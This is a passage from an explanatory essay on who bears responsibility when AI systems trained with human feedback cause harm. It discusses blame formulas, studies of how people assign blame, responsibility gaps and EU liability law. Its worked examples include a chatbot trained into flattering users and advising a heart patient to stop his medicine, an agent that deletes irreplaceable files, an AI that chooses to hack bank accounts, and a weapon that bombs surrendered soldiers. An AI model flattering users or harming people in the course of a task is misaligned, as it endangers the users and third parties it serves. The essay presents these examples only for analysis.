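In all these methods, the policy eventually learns from a number. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods on a scale from hand-written moral rules to morality learned entirely from data, with RLHF at the learned end. It recommends combining the two because rules can't cover every situation and learned values, which can cover more, are harder to inspect.

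*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that combines rewards with rules it learns from criticism. In its example, a robot earns rewards for delivering packages across a narrow bridge. The robot could knock people on the bridge into the water, and people sometimes fall in and start to drown. A separate part of the system holds a ranked list of rules, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, wait". It blocks any action that breaks the rules that apply, and the robot chooses from the remaining actions.

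Suppose the robot's two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them. The robot chooses one at random and waits while somebody drowns. A "moral judge" then tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The system adds a rule to rescue drowning people, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks it above the rule the robot followed. Next time, the robot goes to the rescue, and anyone can read the rule that made it do so. If the developer also records who gave each correction, an investigator can ask that person to defend it.

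This gives the judge far more influence than an annotator has. One changed vote in the flattery example moved the chatbot's behaviour by less than a percentage point, whereas one correction here can settle every later conflict between two rules. The judge is therefore responsible for more, and has more reason to think about cases beyond the one she is judging. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, accepts that a robot with this ranking might push a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning, and calls that arguably sound reasoning. Many people would disagree, but they could identify the rule they dispute.

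The proposal is still at an early stage. Dargasz built the first working version and reports promising results in a simulated bridge world. She suggests that a group of stakeholders could act as the judge, but her experiments used a program with fixed rules. Human judges would surely contradict one another, and Baum and colleagues leave that problem to later research. They also assume that the system already knows which facts matter morally and which actions would satisfy each obligation. This is manageable with one bridge and two kinds of danger. For a chatbot that gives advice about heart medicine, somebody would have to decide which facts count, and a language model would probably have to identify them in the conversation. The rules would be readable, but whether a rule applied would again depend on what that model had learned from other people's text.

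## Can each party's share of responsibility be measured?

The designer, the engineer, 60 of the annotators and the makers of the base model all helped to produce the chatbot that flattered its users 98% of the time. They could agree on that but disagree about how much each contributed. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify a party's contribution, and psychologists have asked ordinary people to assign numbers to it.

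### When no vote is decisive

Under the usual test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Bad wiring that starts a house fire passes, because the house would not have burned down but for the wiring. The test works less well when many people contribute. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. He would still have won if any one of his voters had voted differently, so none of them passes the test and his victory seems to have no cause, whereas all six of his voters would pass if he had won 6–5.

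The but-for test can fail even when only two people are involved. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. The test therefore implies that her throw didn't cause the bottle to break, but it plainly did.

Chockler and Halpern use a theory of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event, such as Bob's lung cancer, rather than general patterns, such as smoking causing cancer. A contribution counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some other things happened differently. If any five of the eleven voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive, so all eleven are causes. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke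 would have depended on her throw. A further condition rules out Billy's throw because his rock never hit the bottle.

They then define a party's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's contribution becomes decisive. Anyone who isn't a cause gets zero. Each voter has degree 1/6 in the 11–0 election and degree 1 in the 6–5 election, and Suzy has degree 1/2.

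In the flattery example, the outcome is that the chatbot flatters more than half the time, and $\beta$ and the evenly balanced starting model stay fixed. If nine of the 60 annotators who chose flattery had switched, the vote would have been 51–49. One more switch would have made it 50–50, and the chatbot would have flattered exactly half the time. Each of the 60 therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, and the 40 who chose candour have degree zero. The designer has degree 1, because her alternative instructions would have reversed the outcome on their own.

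These degrees add up to 7, so they aren't shares of a whole. They measure how close each party came to being decisive, and they depend on the exact outcome. The engineer has degree zero here, since no value of $\beta$ would have reduced flattery to half. But if the outcome is that the chatbot flatters more than 90% of the time, her degree is 1, because setting $\beta$ to 1 would have reduced flattery to 60%. The annotators' degree rises to 1/5, since five switches would have reduced it to 88%. The engineer and her critics will therefore want to measure responsibility for different outcomes.

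The degrees of responsibility also depend on which other changes the calculation allows. If the starting model had flattered only 2% of the time, the trained chatbot would have flattered 54% of the time with 60 votes and 44% with 59. A single vote would then be decisive, so allowing this change raises each annotator's degree for the original outcome from 1/10 to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern mention a refinement that excludes unreasonable changes, but somebody still has to decide whether a starting model that rarely flatters is a reasonable alternative.

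Many parties can also have a degree of responsibility of 1. The manager who approved the training does, because without training the chatbot would have flattered only half the time. So does the company that supplied the electricity. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a version of the theory that accounts for what is normal, which could help an investigator discount the electricity supply as a cause. The investigator would then have to decide whether rewarding a model for users' approval was normal too.

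### Dividing a total

An investigator who wants shares that add up to a whole can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a chatbot gives the heart patient dangerous advice only if the designer rewards approval and either the developer sets a very small $\beta$ or the feedback providers strongly favour flattery. All three happen. There are six orders in which the three parties could have joined.

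| Order of joining | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Designer, developer, providers | Developer |
| Designer, providers, developer | Providers |
| Developer, designer, providers | Designer |
| Developer, providers, designer | Designer |
| Providers, designer, developer | Designer |
| Providers, developer, designer | Designer |

The designer completes the harm in four of the six orders, so her share is 2/3, and the developer and the providers get 1/6 each. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the designer has degree 1 and the other two have 1/2 each, because either would have been decisive if the other hadn't contributed.

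Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend using the Shapley value to divide blame. They set three conditions: the individual shares must add up to the group's blame, renaming people must not change their shares, and someone who adds more to every possible group's blame must not get a smaller share. An earlier mathematical result shows that only the Shapley value meets all three.

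It can even divide the flattery between $\beta$ and the votes, which can't be done without a rule of this kind. A baseline with a $\beta$ of 1 and an even vote gives 50% flattery. Changing only the votes to 60–40 gives 60%, changing only $\beta$ to 0.1 still gives 50%, and changing both gives 98.3%. The votes therefore add 10 points if they change first and 48.3 if they change second. Their share of the total 48.3-point rise is the average, about 29 points, and the other 19 go to $\beta$. But the choice of 1 as the baseline for $\beta$ is arbitrary. With a baseline of 5, the votes get about 25 points and $\beta$ gets 23.

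The philosopher David Cooper, whose argument Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, would object to measuring each party's share. He compares collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient supplies a particular amount of it. He would reject the condition that all of a group's blame must be divided among its members. The interaction between $\beta$ and the votes supports him, since $\beta$ has no effect when the votes are even. The Shapley value still makes sense as a convention for dividing costs. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied it to compensation cases in which the damage each person did depended on what others had done earlier, and found that the results seemed to fit some past judgments.

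### What each party knew, and what it could have done

None of these numbers depends on what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate "degree of blame", roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

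Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also take account of what it would have cost to act differently. If a person did $a$ and could have done $a'$, their blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the harm was with $a$ than with $a'$, or zero if it was no more likely, and $c$ is the cost of each action. The number $N$ must be larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative they had.

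Suppose a manager can release a chatbot today or spend two weeks testing it for flattery. The chance of serious harm is 30% if she releases it today and 5% if she tests it, so $\delta$ is 0.25. If the delay costs 2 units and $N$ is 10, her blameworthiness for skipping the test is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. If $N$ is 2.5, it is 0.05. The facts are the same in both cases, and the fourfold difference comes from the choice of $N$, which reflects how far someone thinks the delay excuses her.

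The formula also requires a set of probabilities, which don't have to be the manager's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings that came with it. They would use the probabilities he should have had.

An annotator's blameworthiness is usually close to zero under this formula, because she can expect the result to be the same whichever reply she picks. The same reasoning seems to excuse people who clearly did something wrong together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each man expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that holding back would achieve nothing, and overfishes too. The fish die, and each man's blameworthiness is almost zero.

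They solve this by asking what the group could have done and how hard it would have been to organise. A group of fishermen has little blame to divide if no two of them speak the same language, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines. Annotators who work separately through an outside platform are more like the fishermen with no common language. The employees of one company can hold a meeting, so each has a much weaker excuse if he says that his own part made little difference.

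In another of their examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that every member wanted to pass. One member voted no and had a lot to lose by switching her vote, and her blameworthiness is 0.073. If she had less to lose, it would be 0.120. A member who voted yes, but had the same beliefs and as much to lose by switching, still has a blameworthiness of 0.022 because she could have put pressure on the others. On this view, an engineer who disagreed with a release but told nobody would bear some blame.

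### Decisions made one after another

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each person only one action, but the people who train and release a chatbot make a series of decisions, and each person can respond to the others' earlier decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study blame in such settings in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021). *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers settings where each agent also sees only part of the situation.

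Timing creates a separate difficulty, which Herlau (2022) illustrates with a camper in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*. The camper gets 10 points for using a safe campsite and 20 for using an unsafe one, which is easier to reach. Camping at the unsafe site starts a forest fire, and he loses 100 points if the forest burns, but a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway. The camper therefore ends up with −90 points at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, so an agent trained on these rewards learns to start the fire.

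Herlau wants the agent to lose points only for fires it causes, and he bases the agent's blame on how much sooner its action makes the harm happen. If the forest would otherwise have burned in ten days and the camper burns it in two, the simplest version of his measure gives a blame of $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. By this measure, a company that releases a flattering chatbot a few months before a rival would have gets some blame.

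### How ordinary people assign blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US about a story in which an AI system hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In some versions, the user had told it to hack the bank. In others, the user had only told it to "generate money quickly", and it chose the hacking itself. Some versions also described the developer, which had either ignored a warning from its own safety tests or failed to test the system properly. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings. Between 54 and 81 people judged each version.

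| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| AI chose the hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| User ordered the hack, developer ignored a warning | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose the hack, developer didn't test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the crime, but they still blamed the developer. They blamed the developer about as much for inadequate testing as for ignoring a warning, although the user's behaviour also differed between those two stories and may have affected the result. People also judged humans more harshly than machines. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank, his average blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

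Describing more parties changed the ratings too. In the version where the AI chose the hack, mentioning the developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the AI's. In another experiment, the researchers left the developer out and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though his actions were the same and the separate scales let people blame one party more without blaming another less. A company that lists every contractor and component involved in its chatbot might, intentionally or not, reduce the blame people assign to someone else on the list.

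Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 people in the US act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, such as an AI system that deleted a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them gave an AI less fault for revealing confidential text because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that."

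The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the AI's share had gone entirely to the company, the company would have had 55%. If it had been divided among the other three in proportion to their original shares, the victim would have had about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The participant instead gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which lowered the company's share.

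When the AI was removed, the victim or the user took on at least part of its share in 71 of the 97 judgements in which people had blamed it. Much of this happened because people kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or the user gained more than that would explain. The story was the same for both questions, so if people's percentages measured only what each party had done, removing the AI would not have made the victim look worse compared with the company.

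People's percentages were more reliable for ranking the parties than for measuring each one's share of the fault. The team asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When a participant's answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, the participant gave that party at least as large a share 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

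Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the crime and what the developer had done about safety, while Nguyen and colleagues varied the case and the legal rules they explained to participants. Neither team varied how the AI had been trained, included annotators, or separated the person who designs a reward from the person who builds the training algorithm. Their experiments therefore can't show whether people would blame a developer less for a reward learned from human feedback than for one it wrote by hand. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same story about deleted files and changing only the sentence that describes the reward.

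### From a number to a judgement

Calculating each party's share of responsibility can rule out some excuses. An annotator can't deny her part in the flattery by saying that her vote wasn't decisive, because by that reasoning none of the 60 annotators had any part in it. The fishermen example shows why employees who could have stopped a release together can't deny responsibility by saying that none of them could have stopped it alone. The calculation also requires people to specify which outcome they mean and what they think each party should have done instead.

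But a high degree of responsibility doesn't establish blame. The cook whose supplier labelled peanut oil as sunflower oil has degree of responsibility 1 for his guest's illness, although he did nothing wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Their formula makes him fully blameworthy for that one death, although most people think his choice was reasonable. They therefore define intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action been unable to affect it. The man would still have diverted the trolley if the one person had been safe, so he didn't intend that death.

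A low degree of responsibility doesn't mean that an annotator is innocent, either. One who picked the flattering reply because she hoped it would mislead sick people has degree 1/10, and so does one who thought it was kinder. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out why each chose it.

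## Can a harm leave no one responsible?

Everyone involved in a harm may have had good reasons for what they did. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to tidy office computers. The reward designer writes clear instructions that put the safety of users' files ahead of neatness. The annotators are experienced office workers who have plenty of time and judge honestly. The engineer tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the one that leads to the fewest mistakes. The company then tests the agent on 10,000 jobs, and the agent never destroys anything of value. A month after release, it deletes a historian's only recordings of interviews with people who have since died, because the file names look like those of temporary files.

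Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. The historian feels that somebody should answer for her loss. But nobody at the company knew her recordings existed, and everyone there did their job properly. Her case could be a responsibility gap, an ordinary accident or a failure the investigator has missed.

### Losing control of a learning machine

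Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that responsibility for a machine normally follows control over it. People can learn from an operating manual what the machine will do, which gives them control over it and makes them responsible for using it. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

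Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay, although he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

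In Matthias's account, programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error in it, but someone who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and can only test it. In reinforcement learning, the machine also learns by trial and error while it works, so its developer has to let it make mistakes. The control that developers lose passes to the machine's surroundings, including its users. Matthias doesn't expect people to give up such machines, so he thinks they must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility, both morally and legally.

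His argument only partly fits RLHF. The agent's network is as hard to read as he describes, but most of its trial and error happens before release. A developer can stop the training, test the finished policy as often as it likes, and release the version it tested. Users gain more influence if the developer trains the next version on their ratings, but the developer decides whether to do so.

Error rates are very useful to a company deciding whether to release a product, though Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. Suppose the tidying agent destroys something irreplaceable in one of every 50,000 jobs on average. A test of 10,000 jobs would have an 82% chance of revealing no such loss. If customers then ran a million jobs a month, about 20 of those jobs would cause a loss like the historian's.

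The company doesn't know the true failure rate, but it can work out that its clean record is weak evidence of safety. Even if the rate were 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 losses a month, about one such trial in 20 would find no failures. The company could therefore have foreseen that the agent might destroy somebody's files, though not that it would delete the historian's recordings.

### A weapon that chooses its own targets

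In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and he compares them to parents whose children have left their care. Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but he thinks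 it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. That leaves the machine, but he says nobody could punish it unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but too immature to be responsible for what he does. He argues that a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

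The comparison with child soldiers also supports the opposite conclusion, that someone is responsible. The commander didn't control each shot, but he decided to give a gun to someone who couldn't answer for using it. Sparrow himself counts this among the reasons using child soldiers is wrong, so the commander did something wrong. Sparrow could still object that sending a child into battle is a different wrong from the massacre the child then commits, and that it would be unfair to punish the commander as if he had ordered the massacre.

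In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem. A company also has a hierarchy, and its managers can say who must check what. But RLHF often involves people outside that hierarchy. For example, *Rufus-Air* used a borrowed reward model, and its developers had no authority over the people whose judgements that reward model was based on.

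### Four gaps

After the historian's loss, the designer can say that her instructions protected users' files. The annotators can say that none of the runs they compared included files with names like the historian's. The engineer can say that he fitted the reward to the annotators' choices, and the company can say that its tests found nothing wrong. All of them are telling the truth, and each is referring the historian to someone else.

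In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four problems. They argue that learning machines make these problems worse, but that bureaucracies and companies had some of them long before. They also note that engineers who work in large networks can easily shift responsibility to others, and that sometimes they are right to do so.

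A *culpability gap* arises when nobody is a fair target of blame for a harm that people could have avoided. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a crash in a partly automated car, involving a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, several public agencies and the other drivers whose data helped to train the system. RLHF adds annotators to such a list. This widens the gap mainly because the annotators and the engineer know different things, and a danger may be visible only to someone who knows both. The length of the list matters less, because adding an innocent person doesn't excuse anyone else.

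A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system made a diagnosis. A learned reward probably widens this gap the most, because no one person wrote it. The designer, the annotators and the engineer can each explain their own decision, but even together their explanations may not show why the agent treated the historian's interviews as rubbish.

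A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how decisions in public offices have moved from caseworkers, who met the people concerned, to software experts and data analysts, who often work for private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain errors in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. If a benefits office used an agent trained with RLHF, annotators who had never met a claimant or an official would also influence its decisions. The learned reward would widen this gap too, but only because a public body had chosen to use the agent.

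The fourth is a gap in *active responsibility*, which concerns people's duties before anything goes wrong. People may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, like a manager who believes she isn't responsible for her product's effects on privacy. Or they may know their duty but lack the training or the will to carry it out, like a soldier who knows the laws of war but can't resist pressure to misuse a new weapon. A designer who uses a learned reward may be tempted to overlook her duty by telling herself that the annotators supply the values.

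A company can narrow this gap by telling particular people what they must check. This would also narrow the culpability gap, because a person who was supposed to check something and didn't can fairly be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that the four gaps are connected. They worry that people who can escape blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to get compensation, and that an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

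One recommendation is to design systems for "meaningful human control". *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) explains that this has two parts. The system's behaviour should follow human interests, and it should be traceable to people who understand how the system works and why it matters morally. RLHF helps with the first part, since its purpose is to make an agent do what people want. But it can make the second harder, because many people contribute and few understand more than their own contribution.

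### A gap or an accident?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap when everyone has met a reasonable standard. Lang and colleagues compare this view to quality control in a factory. A buyer might accept batches with up to 2.5% defective goods, and a hospital might similarly accept a diagnostic system that is right 97.5% of the time.

In a related position that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. People accept that nobody is to blame for such a collapse. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technology allowed, both overall and for each person exposed to it. On this view, the historian has suffered a terrible accident for which nobody is to blame.

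Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. Suppose the tidying agent could have kept deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. If none of the company's competitors did this, the company met the ordinary standard, but the historian could fairly say that the standard was too low. Following a poor standard might be a good excuse for a junior engineer, but it is a weaker one for a company that had the money and expertise to see that it was poor.

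Other philosophers trace the harm back to an earlier decision. Lang and colleagues cite Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) for this approach. They also describe Ezio Di Nucci's view that whoever delegates a task to an AI system is responsible for the result. On this view, if a hospital uses software to run a weighted lottery for scarce treatments, its staff are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board divided in the same proportions.

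This is a strong reply to Matthias. Someone who releases an unpredictable agent can't use its unpredictability as a complete excuse, because they chose to release it anyway. But that choice may not have been wrong. Tracing shows the historian that the company has to justify the release, and the company might be able to do so, for example if the agent loses far fewer files than office workers do and the company took every easy precaution.

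Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) use both replies in *The risks of autonomous machines* to deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose risks are morally acceptable. The annotators who trained the tidying agent had no say over its risks and would rarely be among those indirectly at fault.

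A company can also be responsible when none of its employees is, as in the problem of many hands. The company might be responsible here if the designer knew that customers kept irreplaceable recordings on their computers and the engineer knew that the agent judged files by their names. But if nobody knew either fact or had reason to find it out, the company is no more responsible than its employees.

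These replies resolve most supposed gaps. Either the standard was good and the harm was an accident, or somebody can be blamed for a bad standard, a careless release or a failure to share information. A real gap is most likely when no single organisation oversees the whole process. One group might publish a reward model that favours tidy folders, another might publish an agent that relies on file names, and a small firm might combine them. The reward model and the agent could each have passed sensible tests. The firm should answer for combining them, but it may have had no access to the data that would have revealed the danger. Even then, the firm can often fairly be asked why it released something it couldn't test properly.

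Some philosophers, including Peter Königs, accept that responsibility gaps exist but argue that they need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that calling something a responsibility gap and being indifferent to it makes as little sense as speaking of a calamity that bothers nobody. But Königs could choose another name, and the historian would be no closer to knowing what anyone owes her. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. The engineer might agree, since a gap could protect him from unfair blame, but the historian has less reason to.

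The disagreement may partly reflect how loosely people use the term "responsibility gap". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares the definitions in use, concludes that the concept is defective, and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Even if the historian's loss was an accident, the company would be wrong to dismiss it as if a stranger's product had deleted her files. Several philosophers have tried to explain what people in the company's position owe when they have done nothing blameworthy.

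The philosopher Goetze holds that developers are tied to what their software does, much as citizens are tied to what their country does. Goetze calls this tie "moral entanglement" and the resulting responsibility "vicarious". Grodzinsky and colleagues warn that this idea can let guilty people off too lightly. If someone writes a program for hijacking heart pacemakers and another person uses it to kill, the programmer is directly to blame for the deaths and owes more than shame and an explanation. Moral entanglement fits the designer of the tidying agent much better, because she tried to protect people's files.

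Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, bases responsibility on delegation. She treats the machine as a proxy that acts for its principals, the people who delegate to it. In her view, harm by the machine is attributable to them even if they couldn't control or foresee it at the time. In one of her examples, a robot in a care home helps residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, and the robot injures his shoulders and wrists.

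Porter distinguishes principals who delegate on the spot, such as a care home's manager, from those who design, limit and approve the system beforehand. Both share responsibility for the harm, and they are also to blame if they were negligent. On her strict view, even careful principals can be to blame if they considered only how likely and severe a harm was, and their purpose in using the system didn't justify the risk.

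In the historian's case, Porter's account would include the company and whoever decided to install the agent. It would probably leave out the annotators, who influenced the agent's behaviour but didn't decide to use it. If the historian told the agent to tidy her computer, she may be a principal too. Her loss would then be partly attributable to her, though that would not mean she was to blame.

Drawing partly on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, Lang and colleagues propose that people take on responsibility voluntarily. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is confident that it is benign, so he defers to it, and the patient dies of cancer. His decision was reasonable given the evidence. Lang and colleagues think that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should each accept some responsibility for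 such deaths, so that no one person carries it all. They leave open whether this would work outside medicine.

They call this "forced supererogation". A supererogatory act goes beyond what duty requires, but here the only alternative is to do something wrong, though not blameworthy. They admit that the phrase may sound contradictory. The difficulty is that if it would be wrong for the hospital to refuse responsibility, its acceptance isn't voluntary in the way a gift is.

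Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a simpler solution to Sparrow's problem: a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. If that person agrees freely, making them bear the consequences is less unfair. But consent doesn't make them guilty of a massacre they neither ordered nor foresaw.

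Whether accepting responsibility can replace blame depends on what blame is for. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame expresses the feelings of people who have been wronged, reinforces shared rules, discourages harmful behaviour and can help victims get compensation.

Accepting responsibility can discourage harm better than blame does. Suppose the agent causes 20 serious losses a month, and the company promises to pay £2,000 for each, or £40,000 a month. If keeping deleted files for 30 days would cost £10,000 a month and prevent most of the losses, the company now has a good reason to do it, even if no competitor does. Fear of blame might not have been enough, since the company already met the ordinary standard. But the promise has this effect only if the company would lose something by breaking it. An executive who announces that she takes full responsibility, then pays nothing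 and changes nothing, does not discourage harm. She may even make it harder to find out what happened, if people stop asking about the designer's instructions and the engineer's tests.

Having a volunteer accept responsibility works less well when people want reasons. Sparrow holds that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted as they did. A volunteer can't tell them why, because he didn't make the decision. The historian's company can at least explain why it released the agent and how it tested it. This is one reason to prefer that the people who made those decisions accept responsibility, rather than someone who merely has a senior title.

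Someone who volunteers to take responsibility also doesn't become a proper target for resentment. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about gaps depends partly on an older dispute about the significance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. If resentment is an essential part of holding someone responsible, a company that accepts responsibility for an accident is offering the historian something different. She can accept its apology and its money, but it would be a mistake to resent its engineer as she would resent a man who had wiped her recordings out of spite.

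## How do law and documentation assign responsibility?

Courts can separate compensation from blame, much as the historian can accept a company's money without deciding whether anyone there deserves her resentment. They can often decide who must pay for a harm without finding out where it began. A driver whose brakes fail can usually win a lawsuit by showing that the carmaker sold her a car with bad brakes and that they caused her crash. She doesn't have to identify the worker who fitted them badly.

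### Careless decisions and defective products

A claimant who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused the harm as a result. Under strict product liability, she has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose the man with the heart condition sues the company whose chatbot told him to stop taking his medicine. For a negligence claim, he has to show that the company made a careless decision. He could argue that it rewarded the chatbot for users' approval without testing it for flattery, although it should have foreseen the danger. For a strict liability claim, he could argue that a chatbot that gives such advice isn't safe enough to sell. Evidence about the reward would help him, but he wouldn't have to show that the reward caused the reply.

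He may also find it harder to prove causation in negligence. Suppose that, as in the earlier flattery example, the chatbot misleads 98 in 100 heart patients as trained, 60 with $\beta$ at 1, and 12 with the new labelling instructions. If he says the engineer carelessly set $\beta$ too low, the company can reply that the higher setting would still have misled 60 of those 98 patients. That leaves about a 39% chance (38 in 98) that a careful engineer would have saved him. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so he would probably lose. If he blames the instructions instead, the chance is about 88%, and he would probably win. In strict liability he can avoid choosing which mistake to blame by comparing the reply he got with a safe one.

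### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider of an AI system, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. This definition covers the company behind a chatbot but not the annotators it hires. The act mainly sets rules for regulators to enforce and doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence.

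*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's strict product liability rules for products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the new rules, *Liability for defective products*, gives the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. The old rules, from 1985, still apply to earlier products.

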